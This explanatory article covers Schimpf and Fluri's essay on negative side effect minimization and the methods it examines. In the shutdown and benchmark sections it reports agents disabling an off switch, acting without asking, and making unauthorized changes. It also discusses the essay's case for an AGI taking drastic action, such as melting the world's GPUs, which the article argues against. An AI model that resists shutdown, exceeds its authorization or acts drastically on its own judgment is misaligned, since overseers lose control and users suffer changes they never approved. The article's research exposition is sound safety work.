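# Fabian Schimpf on AI side effects, robustness and the limits of prediction

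## Who is Fabian Schimpf, and which methods did he and Lukas Fluri examine?

Fabian Schimpf is an aerospace engineer who moved around 2022 into AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. His main public work in the field is *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, an essay he and Lukas Fluri published in May 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. It examines methods for keeping an AI agent from doing damage that nobody asked for. Schimpf and Fluri argue that the leading methods fail three requirements for real-world use: they should provide guarantees before first deployment, work when the agent sees only part of its world, and allow drastic action when it is right. Schimpf has also written a short post on robustness (how far a system keeps behaving as intended on unusual or hostile inputs) and a number of forum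 comments.

### From gliders to alignment

Schimpf studied aerospace engineering at the University of Stuttgart, interned at NASA, and then worked on asteroid exploration and autonomous soaring at Stuttgart's Flight Mechanics and Controls lab. Schimpf's website lists ten publications, on subjects from landing sites on small solar system bodies to motion sickness in helicopter passengers.

Schimpf's research on soaring is the part of his work that leads toward AI. A glider has no engine and climbs by circling in rising air. The University of Stuttgart's *Autonomous Soaring* project develops algorithms that find and use these updrafts, and tests them in real flights. Schimpf's soaring papers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Approach for Autonomous Cross-Country Soaring* (2023), which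 he wrote with Stefan Notter and two others, addresses a trade-off glider pilots always face. Circling covers no distance, but it gains height that lets the glider fly farther later.

He used the same mathematics at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams of people, many new to the field, spend some months on a research project. He and his co-author, Lukas Fluri, took part in the 2022 edition, and the essay came out of their project there.

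In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on threats to humanity's long-run prospects, awarded Schimpf a six-month stipend of $28,875 for alignment research, including independent research on the limits of predictability. When his site was last updated, in January 2024, he was working on robustness in deep learning and on its use for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The fund still supported him, and Andrea Iannelli of the University of Stuttgart mentored him.

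### The vase and the reward function

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to carry a box across a room. She writes a reward function, which is a rule for scoring the robot's actions, and trains the robot to maximize its score. The rule might give a point for arriving with the box and subtract a little for every second on the way. A vase stands on the shortest path. The rule has no penalty for breaking it, so a robot that walks through the vase scores higher than one that goes around it.

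The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. It is a negative side effect because people would object to it. The robot did what the rule rewards, so it has not malfunctioned.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Schimpf and Fluri write as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, such as "robot by the door, vase whole". A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces reward for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received two steps later counts as 0.81. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state in full.

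A penalty for breaking the vase protects the vase, but the robot can still scratch the floor, pull down the curtains or block the fire exit. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call it impractical to penalize every bad effect explicitly. They compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. In practice, designers watch the agent misbehave, add a penalty and watch again. This is slow, and as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, it doesn't address side effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed.

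Schimpf and Fluri reach the same conclusion from the number of possible states. The universe has practically infinitely many, people can put well-judged values on only a few, and ignoring the value of the rest can end in catastrophe, so designers need some blanket way of assigning value to the world. This argument slightly overstates the case, because a rule such as "leave the furniture where it is" covers any number of states at once, and some methods do use features of that kind. But somebody has to supply those features, and the list can have gaps too.

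A flat ban on irreversible change fares no better. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind, set the vase beside an omelette. A robot that must never make its starting state unreachable can never break an egg, however much the cook wants breakfast. Their alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

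r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state the world would have been in under a different course of events, usually one where the agent does nothing. The deviation measure d calculates how far the agent has moved the world from that baseline, and the designer chooses λ to set how heavily that deviation is penalized. (The 2018 paper uses β for this weight; Schimpf and Fluri use λ throughout.) Even a modest penalty can make the robot go around a vase, since the detour takes only a few seconds. The same penalty won't stop it from breaking eggs to make an omelette, because it can't complete the task without breaking them.

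### Compared with what?

Choosing a baseline is surprisingly hard. Using the starting state, an obvious choice, causes problems in any world that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant on a grid, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no action can bring it back. An agent that loses points for every departure from the starting state therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt. In the tests, agents with two of the three deviation measures did so, a behavior the researchers call interference.

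If the penalty instead compares the current world with the world as it would now be had the agent never acted, the agent loses that motive, since the customer eats either way. But it gains a motive to undo its own work. For example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back. Several versions of the penalty produced this behaviour, known as offsetting.

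Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Under this stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for a change only once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tower, the falling vase is already part of the baseline by the time it shatters. The remedy is an inaction rollout, which compares a simulated future in which the agent acts and then stays idle with one in which it stays idle from now on. Schimpf and Fluri leave rollouts out of the formula they print, which they present as the method's simplest form, but they criticize rollouts later in the essay.

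Rollouts can also fail. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never moved gives it a reason to close the door. But closing the door offsets an earlier action, and a baseline that encourages the agent to undo harm also encourages it to undo good, so choosing between baselines is partly a choice of which error to accept.

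Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee would not be penalized.

### Relative reachability

The deviation measure is the other half of the design. A crude one asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. After any irreversible act the answer is no, so the agent pays the maximum for one broken vase and the same for a hundred. Relative reachability asks how many states have become harder to reach:

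d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(ρ(s′ₜ₊₁; s) − ρ(sₜ₊₁; s), 0), summed over all states s

ρ(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. It equals a discount factor γᵣ raised to the power N, where N is the number of steps the best policy (rule for choosing actions) takes to get from x to y. If chance plays a part, ρ is the average of this value. Nearby states score close to 1 and unreachable ones score 0. If γᵣ is exactly 1, distance doesn't matter and ρ is the probability of ever reaching y. The "max" discards gains, so only losses count, and dividing by |S|, the number of states, turns the sum into an average. The original paper and the forum essay both write R for reachability, but the essay also uses R for reward, so ρ is used here to avoid confusion. The two formulas otherwise agree.

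In an invented example of the measure, the robot earns 1.0 for taking the path through the vase and 0.7 for taking the detour. The world has ten states, and the vase is whole in four of them. Each route counts as a single action, and γᵣ is 1. If the robot stands still, it can still reach all ten states. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach the four states in which the vase is whole. Each of those four contributes a loss of 1, so the average over all ten states is 0.4. The detour leaves all ten states reachable.

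The path through the vase scores 1.0 − 0.4λ and the detour scores 0.7, so the robot breaks the vase when λ is below 0.75 and takes the detour when λ is above it. For example, the path through the vase scores 0.8 at λ = 0.5 and 0.6 at λ = 1.

The 0.4 penalty depends only on the number of states the robot closes off, so closing off four states nobody cared about would incur the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but this would bring back some of the work the method was supposed to save. The outcome also depends entirely on λ. In their experiments, the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever did best on a hidden score of the designer's true preferences, but a real designer who had that score would have little need for the penalty.

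### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still do at other goals?" The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the right one. In the version from Turner and colleagues in 2020, the agent's reward becomes

r(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over i = 1 to N

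Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal perfectly afterwards. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. Schimpf and Fluri's version is essentially the same, except that they also write the next state into Q, even though Q already averages over the possible next states.

AUP assumes that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are related. Breaking a vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, and a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have specified. Turner and colleagues tested this assumption in 2019 with auxiliary rewards drawn at random. If abilities were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals to get anything like "avoid side effects", but five were enough, at least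 in small grid worlds.

In the vase example, suppose the robot has five auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it first stands still, and two of them require the vase. Breaking the vase changes two of these values by 1, so the average change is 2/5 and the penalty is again 0.4λ. Taking the detour changes none of them. AUP therefore makes the same choices as relative reachability, with the same switch at λ = 0.75.

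In a variant of this example, a door along the detour is about to lock permanently, and the robot keeps it open by passing. One of the five goals lies behind that door. Its value is 1 if the robot takes the detour and 0 if the robot stands still or goes through the vase. Relative reachability would ignore this gain in ability, but AUP penalizes the absolute value of the change, so the detour now has a penalty of 0.2λ. At λ = 1, the detour scores 0.5 and breaking the vase scores 0.6, so the robot breaks the vase. It takes the detour only if λ exceeds 1.5.

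Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses with shutdown in mind. Suppose that if the robot does nothing, its engineers will switch it off to correct a fault. If it hides in the factory, it stays on and can do better at nearly every auxiliary goal than it could if switched off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues' tests support this reasoning for the inaction baseline. Agents with loss-only versions of relative reachability or AUP disabled an off switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions left it alone. The same researchers note that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making changes people would welcome.

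Another difference is that the 2019 version of AUP can divide the summed changes by the total the agent could attain on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, rather than by N. In the scene with the door that total is 4, so the two penalties become 0.5λ and 0.25λ. A value of λ that suits one version may therefore not suit the other. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer attain anything on the auxiliary goals. This made the reward for success 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

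*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP and adjusts λ while the system runs. It does this with conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for keeping error rates within a chosen bound.

### Future tasks

The third method turns the penalty into a bonus. Krakovna and colleagues start from the thought that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, in the same room, with whatever is left of it. So they pay the agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable:

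r = R(sₜ) + λ · D(sₜ) · (1/|S|) · Σ Vᵢ(sₜ, s′ₜ), summed over all states i

Each possible future task i is to reach one particular state, and every task has the same probability, 1/|S|. D(sₜ) is 1 when the current task ends in state sₜ and 1 − γ otherwise, where γ is read as the chance that the current task continues for another step. The baseline state s′ₜ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The original formula again uses β where Schimpf and Fluri use λ, and it allows the tasks to have unequal probabilities.

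Vᵢ depends on how long two imagined agents take to reach the same goal, one starting from the real state and the other from the baseline state, which assumes the agent has been idle. The first to arrive waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. If nothing happens by chance and they take n and n′ steps, Vᵢ is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The real agent therefore earns nothing extra for being better placed than the baseline agent, and nothing for tasks the baseline agent could not complete.

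That last property removes the agent's incentive to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode without the idle double, but left the dish alone when the double was included.

In the vase example, suppose γ is so close to 1 that distance hardly matters. If the robot takes the detour, all ten future tasks remain possible, so the bonus is λ and the total is 0.7 + λ. If it breaks the vase, six remain possible, and the total is 1.0 + 0.6λ. At λ = 0.5 the robot breaks the vase, because that totals 1.3 and the detour totals 1.2. At λ = 1 it takes the detour, which totals 1.7, compared with 1.6 for breaking the vase. The totals are higher than under relative reachability, but the difference between the two routes is the same. Keeping the door from locking would not change the robot's total here.

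The match is expected, because Krakovna and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment the future-task bonus creates the same incentives as the relative-reachability penalty measured from the same baseline. The two differ only by a term that depends on the idle double, which the agent cannot influence. AUP is also closely related. With one auxiliary goal per state and a penalty only for losses, it becomes relative reachability under mild conditions.

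Schimpf and Fluri count about ten approaches to side effects, including learning from human feedback. They chose these three as the state of the art and expect that none of the others meets all three requirements either. But the three are variations on a single idea, that an agent does little harm if it keeps options open, so a fault they share may not apply to methods based on other ideas. An agent that learns from people which changes they mind, for example, need not measure options at all, and Schimpf and Fluri give no separate argument for expecting such methods to fall short.

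## Can these methods be trusted on first use in an unpredictable world?

Schimpf and Fluri want a side-effect minimization method to come with guarantees before its agent first acts in the real world. Its designers should be able to say in which settings it works and which side effects it prevents. Schimpf and Fluri argue from three premises that this protection must work in full from the first step. First, any artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do), will at some point act in the real world for the first time, even if it only answers questions, since answering is also a way of acting. Second, no development environment contains everything the world contains, so nobody can guarantee beforehand that the system is ready. Third, a system can do great harm even on a simple task, as when a robot sent for coffee tramples a small child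 in its way.

Schimpf and Fluri argue that using earlier versions of the system in the world does not solve this problem. An earlier version with the same range of actions would have faced the same problem itself, and one with a narrower range would leave the new actions untested.

### The warm-up problem

The three methods fall short on first use because each calculates its penalty or bonus from quantities the agent has to learn. Relative reachability needs the reachability of each state, and AUP and future tasks need value functions. The robot in the vase example loses 0.4λ for breaking the vase only if it already knows that breaking it makes four states unreachable. Until then, the penalty it calculates could be zero. Schimpf and Fluri call this learning phase a warm-up. A robot that warms up in a simulator may learn things that don't hold outside it, and one that warms up in the real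 room may break the vase before it learns the penalty for doing so.

The warm-up can be long even in a tiny world. Turner and colleagues had the agent act at random for 4,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each to learn the auxiliary values in their 2019 grid worlds. Random actions are harmless on a grid, but nobody would let a factory robot learn this way.

Simulators also have gaps. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product reached Asia. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, note that an agent's plan may cause a side effect that its inaccurate model shows as impossible. They also see an advantage in learned models, since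 one with a rich enough vocabulary can represent effects its users never thought to mention.

Schimpf and Fluri give AUP partial credit for two things. One is Turner and colleagues' proof that the agent's estimates of its penalized values converge with probability 1. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that never stops exploring. It describes the eventual result of learning, not the agent's early behavior, which is the concern on first use. It also doesn't establish that the final policy avoids any particular harm.

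Turner and colleagues also get credit for guidance on λ, the weight of the penalty. They suggest that a designer can lower λ until the agent becomes useful, which reduces the risk of releasing an agent that is too bold. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump from a setting where the agent does nothing to one where it does damage.

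The robot with the locking door shows how this could happen. If standing still scores 0, the AUP robot stands still when λ is above 3.5, takes the detour when λ is between 1.5 and 3.5, and breaks the vase when λ is below 1.5. A designer who tries 4 and then 1 never sees the detour. Smaller steps would reveal it, but in a new environment the designer doesn't know how small they need to be. And starting with a high λ protects the vase only if the agent has already learned an accurate penalty, so the agent still needs a warm-up.

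### A test in a larger world

Schimpf and Fluri also object that the evidence for relative reachability and future tasks comes from a few small grid worlds. They do not make this criticism of AUP, which Turner and colleagues had tested in 2020 in SafeLife, a much larger environment. SafeLife's makers, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, had written in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP and similar measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

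SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbors it has. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or, in another task, for removing red cells. Green cells stand in for the vase and don't affect the reward. The researchers score side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one they would have reached without the agent. The levels are random and have billions of possible states.

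In the standard schedule, training lasted 5 million steps. The agent acted at random for the first 100,000 to supply data for a network that compresses each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal, and the agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue it. The penalty began only after that, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

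| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but they are uneven. On a different set of levels for the first task, AUP left just over half of the side effects. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks. But it failed where new cells appear at random, and its agent usually earned no reward there. AUP was also sensitive to the value of λ. At 0.5 its agent became more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

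The main comparison used the same levels for training and testing, so it provides little evidence about how well the methods transfer to new levels. In another experiment, with a new level every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty, although side effects tended to rise with the number of levels.

The SafeLife results therefore weaken any complaint that AUP works only in toy worlds. They do not solve the warm-up problem, since the agent had no protection for its first 1.1 million steps, and Turner and colleagues accept that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training. Turner and colleagues had not yet tested the method under partial observability.

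### Could any learning system meet this standard?

Schimpf and Fluri admit that, in a sense, all machine learning lacks guarantees. But they argue that engineers can usually release a system, watch it fail and repair it, while there may be no second attempt with a powerful AGI.

Whether this reply is adequate depends on the stakes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road because they were programmed not to run into obstacles. Engineers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are like this, serious enough to need attention but not to justify withdrawing the product. A guarantee before first use is unnecessary for such systems, but it is reasonable to demand one for a system that could do irreversible harm on its first day.

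A designer might also combine two methods, using one to prevent harm during the warm-up and another to shape what the agent finally learns. Lindner and colleagues set aside harm from the learning process because a separate field, safe exploration, studies it, and Turner and colleagues expect AUP to be compatible with that field's techniques. Schimpf and Fluri do not consider such a combination, which would still have to provide the guarantee they ask for.

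Schimpf and Fluri's argument also has a tension. If nobody can guarantee that a system is ready before it is deployed, nobody can unconditionally guarantee a method that relies on what the system has learned. Such a method can be guaranteed only under stated assumptions. They do ask for those assumptions, so the requirement is probably most fairly read as one for a conditional guarantee.

Some later work offers guarantees of this sort. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent that should accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate goals with strictly ordered weights, and one of them is an extended form of AUP. For a single round of action, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times the agent's total error. But that error is the largest over every possible history, including histories unlike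 anything in training. An agent that badly misjudges one rare situation therefore has a large error, even if it is nearly perfect elsewhere. Nayebi says the remaining challenge is data coverage and generalization, which is much like the transfer problem Schimpf and Fluri raise.

The version for many rounds can apply only to agents that heavily discount the future. It requires every safety margin to exceed a term that grows with the discount factor γ. The smallest margin is at most α₄, the weight on low impact, and the term is larger than 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a discount factor values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, so it would give little weight to the delayed effects that worry Schimpf and Fluri.

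Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary computer program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. Predicting whether the agent will misbehave would require predicting whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible. The result does not rule out guarantees for a particular agent designed to be checkable, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The bound in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also holds only in the long run, so it does not cover the first action, and it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

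### Small errors and long forecasts

The argument for the requirement about partial observability (when an agent sees only part of the state of the world, or sees it with error) begins with delayed effects, which people care about when they judge an action. Shooting down a satellite, for example, leaves debris in orbit. To avoid such effects, an agent must predict them. But outside games like chess, it never sees the full state of the world, and physics makes some error in its instruments unavoidable. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny errors grow very quickly. Schimpf and Fluri conclude that even an agent with a complete set of human values could cause a catastrophe, because it would not know the consequences of its actions.

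Suppose an agent's estimate of a system's state is off by 0.1%, and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days the error has doubled ten times, to 102.4%, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring ten times as precisely at the start would extend the useful forecast by less than a week.

All three methods depend on forecasts when effects are delayed, and Schimpf and Fluri count this against all three. Relative reachability averages over every state in the environment, so the agent needs to know them all. AUP also uses rollouts (simulated futures), but Schimpf and Fluri think it should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which doesn't require observing the full state of the environment.

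Future tasks does worst because it simulates an idle double of the agent from the start. In the invented system, an agent on day 30 that simulates the next six days from a fresh measurement ends with an error of 0.8%. The simulation of the idle double has been running for all 30 days, and its error passed 100% on day 20. Fresh measurements can't correct it, because the world in which the agent stayed idle doesn't exist to be measured. This fault comes from the baseline, so a version of relative reachability that compares the world with inaction from the start would share it.

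However, this argument proves less than it seems to. We can predict that July will be warmer than January in Stuttgart without being able to forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Value functions are averages over possible futures, so an agent may estimate them well without knowing which future will occur. It could simulate an action many times from slightly different starting points and average the results. Schimpf and Fluri partly concede this when they exempt AUP from needing full observability.

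Averages over simulations can miss rare disasters. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 simulations will show it. And if the simulator leaves out the mechanism behind the disaster, no number of runs will reveal it. So the requirement still mostly holds for rare catastrophes, but is much weaker for common damage.

Schimpf and Fluri worry that the agent predicts too badly to calculate its penalty. Lindner and colleagues worry about a problem that gets worse as the agent predicts better. In a chaotic world, every step the agent takes leads to a different future from the one in which it stood still, so to an agent that predicts very well, every action looks high-impact. The agent then does nothing unless λ is very small, and a λ that small may allow real damage.

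They suggest comparing probabilities instead, which develops an earlier idea of Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Suppose a robot's movements change which days next month are wet, but the chance of rain on each day is 30% whether or not the robot moves. Comparing two single futures would show differences on many days, while comparing probabilities would show none. Comparing probabilities would still show whether the robot raised the chance of a hurricane. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way.

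They also find problems with other design choices that better forecasts would not fix. AUP's rollouts have the agent act once and then stay idle, so a robot that jumps cannot plan its landing. A penalty also needs the right units. If a chemical plant's controller is penalized by the mass of waste it releases, it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

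Nayebi extends AUP to partial observability by measuring changes in what the agent expects given its beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a vase stands behind a door, and forcing the door would break the vase. If a goal that needs the vase is worth 1 when the vase is whole, forcing the door lowers the goal's expected value from 0.1 to 0, which adds to the penalty. An agent that had never considered that there might be a vase would incur no penalty for it. The extension is therefore an advance on the methods of 2020 because it handles uncertainty that the agent knows about, but it does not handle possibilities that the agent has not considered.

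### Side effects in language-model agents

Many agents now in use are language models that operate tools such as email programs and code editors. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 of them on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorized, and a program compared this list with the changes the agent made. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They did so even in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would count as successes. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These models are older than today's leading ones, so the rates may have changed.

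These agents needed no practice in the simulated office because they already had general knowledge from their training. This avoids part of the problem that Schimpf and Fluri describe. Most runs went well, but that is far from a guarantee that an agent's first run will go well.

The test also complicates their emphasis on hidden states and chaos. The models received the whole starting state of the office as text, and nothing in it was chaotic, but they often could not see the user's intention. One task was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails fitted the description. On ambiguous tasks like this one, agents acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although they were instructed to ask. On the other tasks, 8.4% of runs included an unauthorized change.

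The benchmark counts breaches of permission, which are not necessarily harmful. The overall rate falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count. But forwarding the wrong email can matter a great deal, and a penalty on lost options would probably miss it because the agent can still do nearly everything it could do before.

Asking for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. The designer must choose, as with λ, between an agent that does too much and one that does too little.

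*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) sets out criteria for unintended damage by coding agents, such as deleting unrelated files or giving every user permission to alter a file. An outcome counts only if nobody asked for it and a careful agent could have finished the job without it. Because this standard depends on what a reasonable person would expect, it is closer to the everyday meaning of a negative side effect than a count of reachable states is.

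Some recent software addresses the old concern with irreversibility by checking an agent's actions before they take effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one such guard, POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also discusses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a tool's provider label it "destructive". An agent can use this label before it has learned anything about the tool. But the provider has to supply the label and get it right, and under the protocol it is only advisory.

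## Should a safe AI ever take drastic action?

A method that makes an agent cautious can also hold it back in an emergency. Schimpf and Fluri therefore require a side-effect minimization method to permit some high-impact actions, those that change the world greatly, for better or worse. They assume that people will want to use an aligned AGI (one that pursues what people intend) because it could bring enormous benefits, and that it may have to do something drastic that nobody foresaw. For instance, the first aligned AGI might need to stop the development of unaligned AGIs that would threaten its ability to pursue its goals. In their simplified example, it melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems.

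Schimpf and Fluri admit that this may not fit what AGI designers currently want. They think the answer depends on whether an aligned AI will guard humanity against unaligned ones or people will find some other protection. The alternative they name is not developing AGI and banning progress in AI research. But there are options in between, such as a cautious AGI that detects a dangerous project and warns people, who then shut the project down themselves. That would work only if they acted in time, so the requirement depends on a prediction, for which the essay gives no argument, that human institutions would be too slow or too weak.

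An online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, lists two worries that partly support the requirement. It isn't clear how impact measures help the world reach a good and stable future, and competition pushes people to cut corners on safety, especially where safety requires extra computing or training time. If a careless developer skips the method, another developer's low-impact agent does nothing to prevent the result.

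### The case for restraint

Researchers who design these methods mostly want to prevent drastic action. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna described side-effect minimization as a minimal kind of alignment, in which an agent should at least avoid catastrophe even if it doesn't do exactly what people want. The method is therefore meant for agents whose goals may be wrong, and an agent with the wrong goals could use an exemption for drastic action as easily as one with the right goals.

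Krakovna also connected non-interference with human autonomy. An agent with an incentive to keep options open may try to control its surroundings and stop people from closing options off. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took away a customer's lunch. An AGI that polices the world's computing would interfere with people far more. Schimpf and Fluri criticize AUP because it aims for non-interference and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown), which its designers regard as successes.

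Honest mistakes are a danger too. Suppose an AGI faces 100,000 situations that look like emergencies, of which only 100 call for drastic action, and it judges each one correctly 99% of the time. It will act in 99 of the real emergencies and 999 of the false ones, so about 91% of its drastic actions will be mistakes. If each mistake is on the scale of melting the world's GPUs, 99% accuracy is far too low.

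Schimpf and Fluri also make two different assumptions about the AGI. When they argue that it should be free to act, they assume it is aligned. In the essay's appendix, they assume its reward function is unsafe, which is why it needs a side-effect method. Both could be true of an agent with broadly good aims and a reward function that omits the vase. But if designers cannot tell that agent from one with bad aims, they have little reason to trust either with the GPUs.

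### Do the methods block every high-impact action?

Schimpf and Fluri write that AUP will prevent high-impact interference "at all costs". The formulas do not support this, because each method combines a penalty or bonus with the task reward, and a large enough task reward can outweigh it. In relative reachability, the deviation measure never exceeds 1, so the penalty per step is at most λ. In the future tasks method, the agent can lose at most λ over the whole task, since the discounted weights on its bonus sum to 1. At λ = 1, that agent will take any action that adds more than 1 to its discounted task reward, regardless of how much the action destroys.

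Krakovna and colleagues' tests of future tasks show this on a small scale. In one grid world, the agent had to collect two coins, which vanished when it took them, and the quickest route involved pushing two boxes to where it could never retrieve them. The agent spoiled both boxes when it had no bonus, but with an exactly calculated bonus it spoiled neither and still collected the coins, an irreversible change that its task required. The researchers had set λ to the highest value they tried that still let the agent earn its full task reward, so the method could not block what the task needed.

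Schimpf and Fluri allow for exemptions of this kind, but object that nobody can list in advance every drastic action that deserves one. A broad reward could avoid the need for a list, since a reward of 50 for keeping humanity alive would outweigh the penalty at λ = 1 without mentioning GPUs. But a reward that broad is hard to write correctly, and a large reward can also outweigh the penalty on bad actions. For example, a robot that earns 50 extra for delivering its box a second sooner will break the vase to do so.

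More accurately, the complaint is that the methods cannot tell good high-impact actions from bad ones, which Schimpf and Fluri call the main problem. Krakovna had largely conceded this on AXRP a year earlier, when she said that a useful measure of impact probably cannot ignore human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if someone wanted that particular water. She suggested building human preferences into how the agent describes the world, or into the weights on different options.

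AUP and relative reachability also differ in how they treat a rescue. Suppose a hostile AGI will take over unless the robot acts now, and each of AUP's five auxiliary goals is worth 1 if the robot acts and 0 if it stands still. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so it gives the rescue a penalty of λ, compared with 0.4λ for breaking the vase. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it doesn't penalize the rescue unless the rescue also destroys options that inaction would have kept. This is probably why Schimpf and Fluri accept that a robot using some versions of relative reachability could take good drastic actions.

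### How a second AGI could cancel the bonus

In their appendix, Schimpf and Fluri argue that future tasks can stop working altogether in a world with a second AGI. They present this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments. The argument has five steps:

1. At the start there is only one AGI. Its reward function is unsafe, so its designers add the future-tasks bonus.
2. If this AGI did nothing, somebody would soon develop a second, hostile AGI, which would take the earth apart.
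3. The first AGI may prevent this in the real world. But the method also simulates an idle double that does nothing from the start, and in that simulation the hostile AGI appears.
4. The double can then complete no future task. The first AGI earns a bonus only for tasks that the double can complete too, so its bonus is zero whatever it does.
5. Only the unsafe reward is left.

In the vase example, the detour preserves ten future tasks and breaking the vase preserves six, so the robot normally takes the detour when λ is above 0.75. If the double can complete none of the ten, both options earn a bonus of zero. The detour then totals 0.7 and breaking the vase totals 1.0, so the robot breaks the vase at every value of λ.

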